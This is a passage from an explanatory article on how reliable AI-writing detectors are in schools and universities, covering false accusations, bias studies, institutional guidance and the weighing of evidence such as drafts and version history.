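Even if AI did produce the wording, the student may have been allowed to use it. Karr and colleagues had Gemini improve the old abstracts without seeing the rest of the paper, so the research and its claims were still the original authors'. The detector Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to make the text sound better, which goes further than correcting grammar, but many students would describe their own use of a chatbot the same way. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* describes Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia who got a zero and later lost her scholarship after a detector flagged her paper. She said she had used only Grammarly,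 a writing tool the university recommended.

A flag also doesn't show who used the AI. A tutor, a parent, a translator or another member of a group project may have run the text through a chatbot without telling the student.

An error rate applies only to the model version and the wording of the question that were tested. GPT-5 Nano flagged nearly half of a set of old abstracts as AI-written, while Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, so "an AI said it was AI" means very little unless the accuser names the program. A company may also replace the model behind a chatbot after a teacher tests it but before the teacher relies on it.

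Finally, the writer may differ from the people whose texts were used in the tests. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, ran five free detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh texts from before ChatGPT. Fakespot flagged 25.5% of the human passages, and TMR flagged 81.4%. If 5% of submitted texts were AI-written, 93% of the texts Fakespot flagged and 97% of those TMR flagged would be human-written. Flagging texts at random would be slightly more accurate than using TMR, since 95% of those flagged would be human-written. Ozaman found in October 2026 that GPTZero and Pangram did not list Kazakh among the languages they support, so a school in Kazakhstan can't switch to a better-known detector and assume that its English error rates apply.

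### Non-native writers and other false accusations

The TOEFL experiment made many people believe that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. The same seven detectors wrongly flagged only about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. One explanation was that people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable to a language model, and some early detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI.

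That finding no longer holds for the best commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues collected applications from before ChatGPT, with at least five essays per applicant. GPTZero flagged 0.8% of the applicants and Pangram flagged 0.3%. The team found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also concludes that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

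The old explanation doesn't hold for every language either. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were less predictable than those by native speakers, because grammatical mistakes outweighed the effect of a limited vocabulary. They tested three kinds of detector and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The type of text could matter far more. Their simplest detector, which counted words, wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

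Free detectors remain risky. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers of English had written before ChatGPT, and found false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Corrections by human editors made some detectors more likely to label the manuscripts as AI-written and others less likely. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while another's fell from 17% to 8%. The study did not test Pangram or GPTZero.

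Evidence about other groups is thinner. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) found that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. OpenAI built that detector in 2019 for a much older model, so the result is weak evidence about current detectors. Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. A survey can't confirm that each accusation was false, but a difference this large is a reason to examine which students teachers choose to check, as well as the software.

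Low error rates add up when a school checks everything. If each essay has a 0.5% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, a student who submits forty essays during a degree has about an 18% chance of getting at least one false flag. The master's programme received about 1,250 applications in an average year. If all of the applicants were honest, GPTZero would still flag about ten applications and Pangram about four.

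An accusation can harm a student even if the student wins. Leigh Burrell got a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her grade in a required writing course because her professor believed a chatbot had written it, according to The New York Times, as quoted in NextDraft's *I Know You Are But What Am AI?*. She had to prove otherwise to get the grade restored. Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI* describes how William Quarterman, a senior at the University of California, Davis, learned from the student web portal that he had a zero on a history midterm and that his professor was referring him to the student conduct office. Drexel University's *In the Age of ChatGPT, What’s It Like to Be Accused* describes a study of comments by accused students, one of whom wrote, "Of course she trusts that AI detector more than she trusts us."

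### The argument over detectors

In a Center for Democracy and Technology poll that The Independent cites, 43% of American teachers of grades six to twelve said they used AI detectors in the 2024/25 school year. Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, describes an English teacher, Paige Wyatt, who paid for detection tools herself because her students cheated so often. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* argues for training and responsible use rather than bans, and for rules agreed on by the whole institution rather than set by each instructor.

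A good argument for detectors is that teachers without one will still judge, and will judge worse. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI. Of the essays that the officers thought were more likely AI, 67.8% had that label. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise a 20% suspicion to 34%. That is better than a chatbot with Grok's yes-rates but far worse than a good detector. The officers also gave lower scores to essays they suspected were AI-written, so their suspicions could affect honest applicants who were never accused.

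OpenAI, by contrast, answers the question of whether detectors work with "In short, not in our experience" in its guidance for educators, and says that a detector it tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. In a study quoted by The Independent, members of the European Network for Academic Integrity found that every tool they tested scored below 80% and concluded that such tools "should not be used in academic settings". Both sources' claims about accuracy are out of date for the best detectors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), for example, reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts.

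Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get it past detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged about 4% of them or fewer. A student who has a chatbot polish an honest draft would therefore be much more likely to be flagged than one who has it write everything and then pays to hide it. Better accuracy on ordinary text doesn't solve this problem. The experiment used one humanizer and an earlier version of Pangram, and newer detectors may do better. But the result is a strong reason not to treat a clean result as proof of honesty, and not to punish a student for a flag without finding out what the AI did.

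### What institutions tell their staff

The plainest official advice on a chatbot's claims of authorship is still OpenAI's warning to teachers that such claims have no basis in fact. Universities have written more about detector scores than about these claims. *Challenges with AI Detection Tools*, from Texas A&M University, the flagship of the system that includes the Commerce campus, "strongly advises against sole reliance" on detectors and recommends discussions and probing questions to find out what students understand. It also warns of frequent false positives for non-native writers, though this is now true of only some detectors. Framingham State University's *Detecting AI in Student Papers* treats a score as guidance that can start a conversation, and San José State's guide tells staff to ask the student directly to explain the work.

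Cal State Fullerton suggests that instructors have ChatGPT write an essay from the same assignment and sources, paste in the student's essay, ask it to point out similar wording, and then check its answer by hand. This is much better than asking ChatGPT whether it wrote the student's essay, because the instructor can see whether the shared phrases are there. But two essays on the same sources will share phrases anyway, so the instructor should also compare ChatGPT's essay with one that a person certainly wrote.

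Companies that sell detectors give similar advice. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*, Pangram reports a false-positive rate of about one in 24,000 documents, but tells educators that a high score is not automatic proof and to look for corroborating evidence. Turnitin says its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

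American schoolteachers get less help. Altavena found in a review that most states had issued guidance on AI, but that little of it included concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating. At least 13 states had passed laws on AI in education, and most of these laws directed agencies or districts to write their own guidance.

### Drafts, version history and conversations

A record of how a student wrote an essay can settle a case that a detector's score can't, but people sometimes demand more proof than the record can give. In September 2026 a graduate student wrote on Reddit that a supervisor had accused them of using AI after Pangram flagged a thesis chapter. The student handed over months of notes, drafts and version history, and the supervisor allegedly replied that version history could not rule out AI at some stage. The student then ran one of the supervisor's papers through Pangram, and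 it scored higher than the chapter, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The Daily Dot's *Student Accused Of Using AI Turns The Tables On Professor's Own Paper* (2026) also reported the story, which nobody has independently verified. The student had used a PDF, and Pangram warns that PDFs can cause errors.

The supervisor was right that version history can't rule out AI, but it can still make cheating less likely. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 90% of honest students can show a draft that grew gradually, and that 10% of cheats would fake one. Such a history divides the odds of cheating by nine. After the chatbot's yes in the worked example, it would lower the probability from 24% to about 3%. After a flag from the 97% method, the probability would fall only from 98% to 84%, and a teacher would need to look further. If only 1% of cheats would fake a history, the 98% would fall to 35%. A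 record is stronger evidence if it is harder to fake, so dated notes, abandoned paragraphs and comments from a tutor count for more than timestamps alone.

Some honest students have no such record because they write by hand, dictate, or paste a finished draft into a new file. Collecting it from everyone also has drawbacks. Rachael Zeleny, who runs the writing programme at the University of Baltimore, used an app that recorded every edit in Google Docs, but told her instructors it was "a Band-Aid", according to Digital Trends. Her students now submit handwritten outlines, video reflections and transcripts of their conversations with chatbots.

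A conversation with the student is better evidence of whether they understand the essay's ideas than of who chose its words. A student who can explain why the essay makes its second argument, and what they left out, probably understands the work. But a student can study a chatbot's essay before the meeting, and an honest student may freeze, or struggle to explain in a second language what they wrote carefully a month ago.

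When no such records exist, a school may have to set the work again. At a high school in Seoul, a detection program flagged the writing assignments of about 170 of roughly 240 students, and more than ten admitted using AI when the school asked, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Used AI?*. The school made everyone retake the assessment. Nobody failed because of a score alone, but honest students complained about having to do the work twice.

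A student's earlier writing can also serve as evidence. In *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI*, published in Times Higher Education, the advisers of a student they call Emily say they hired Andrea Nini, a forensic linguist at the University of Manchester, to compare the disputed essay with her earlier work. Nini concluded that the similarities were 178 times more likely if Emily had written the essay than if she hadn't. By Bayes' rule, a committee that was 80% sure of her guilt before seeing this result should have been about 2% sure afterwards. The method needs enough undisputed samples, and it could be less reliable if a chatbot imitated the student's style. The committee also received Emily's essay notes, and it dropped the case with no penalty after her parents had spent about £2,500 on her defence.
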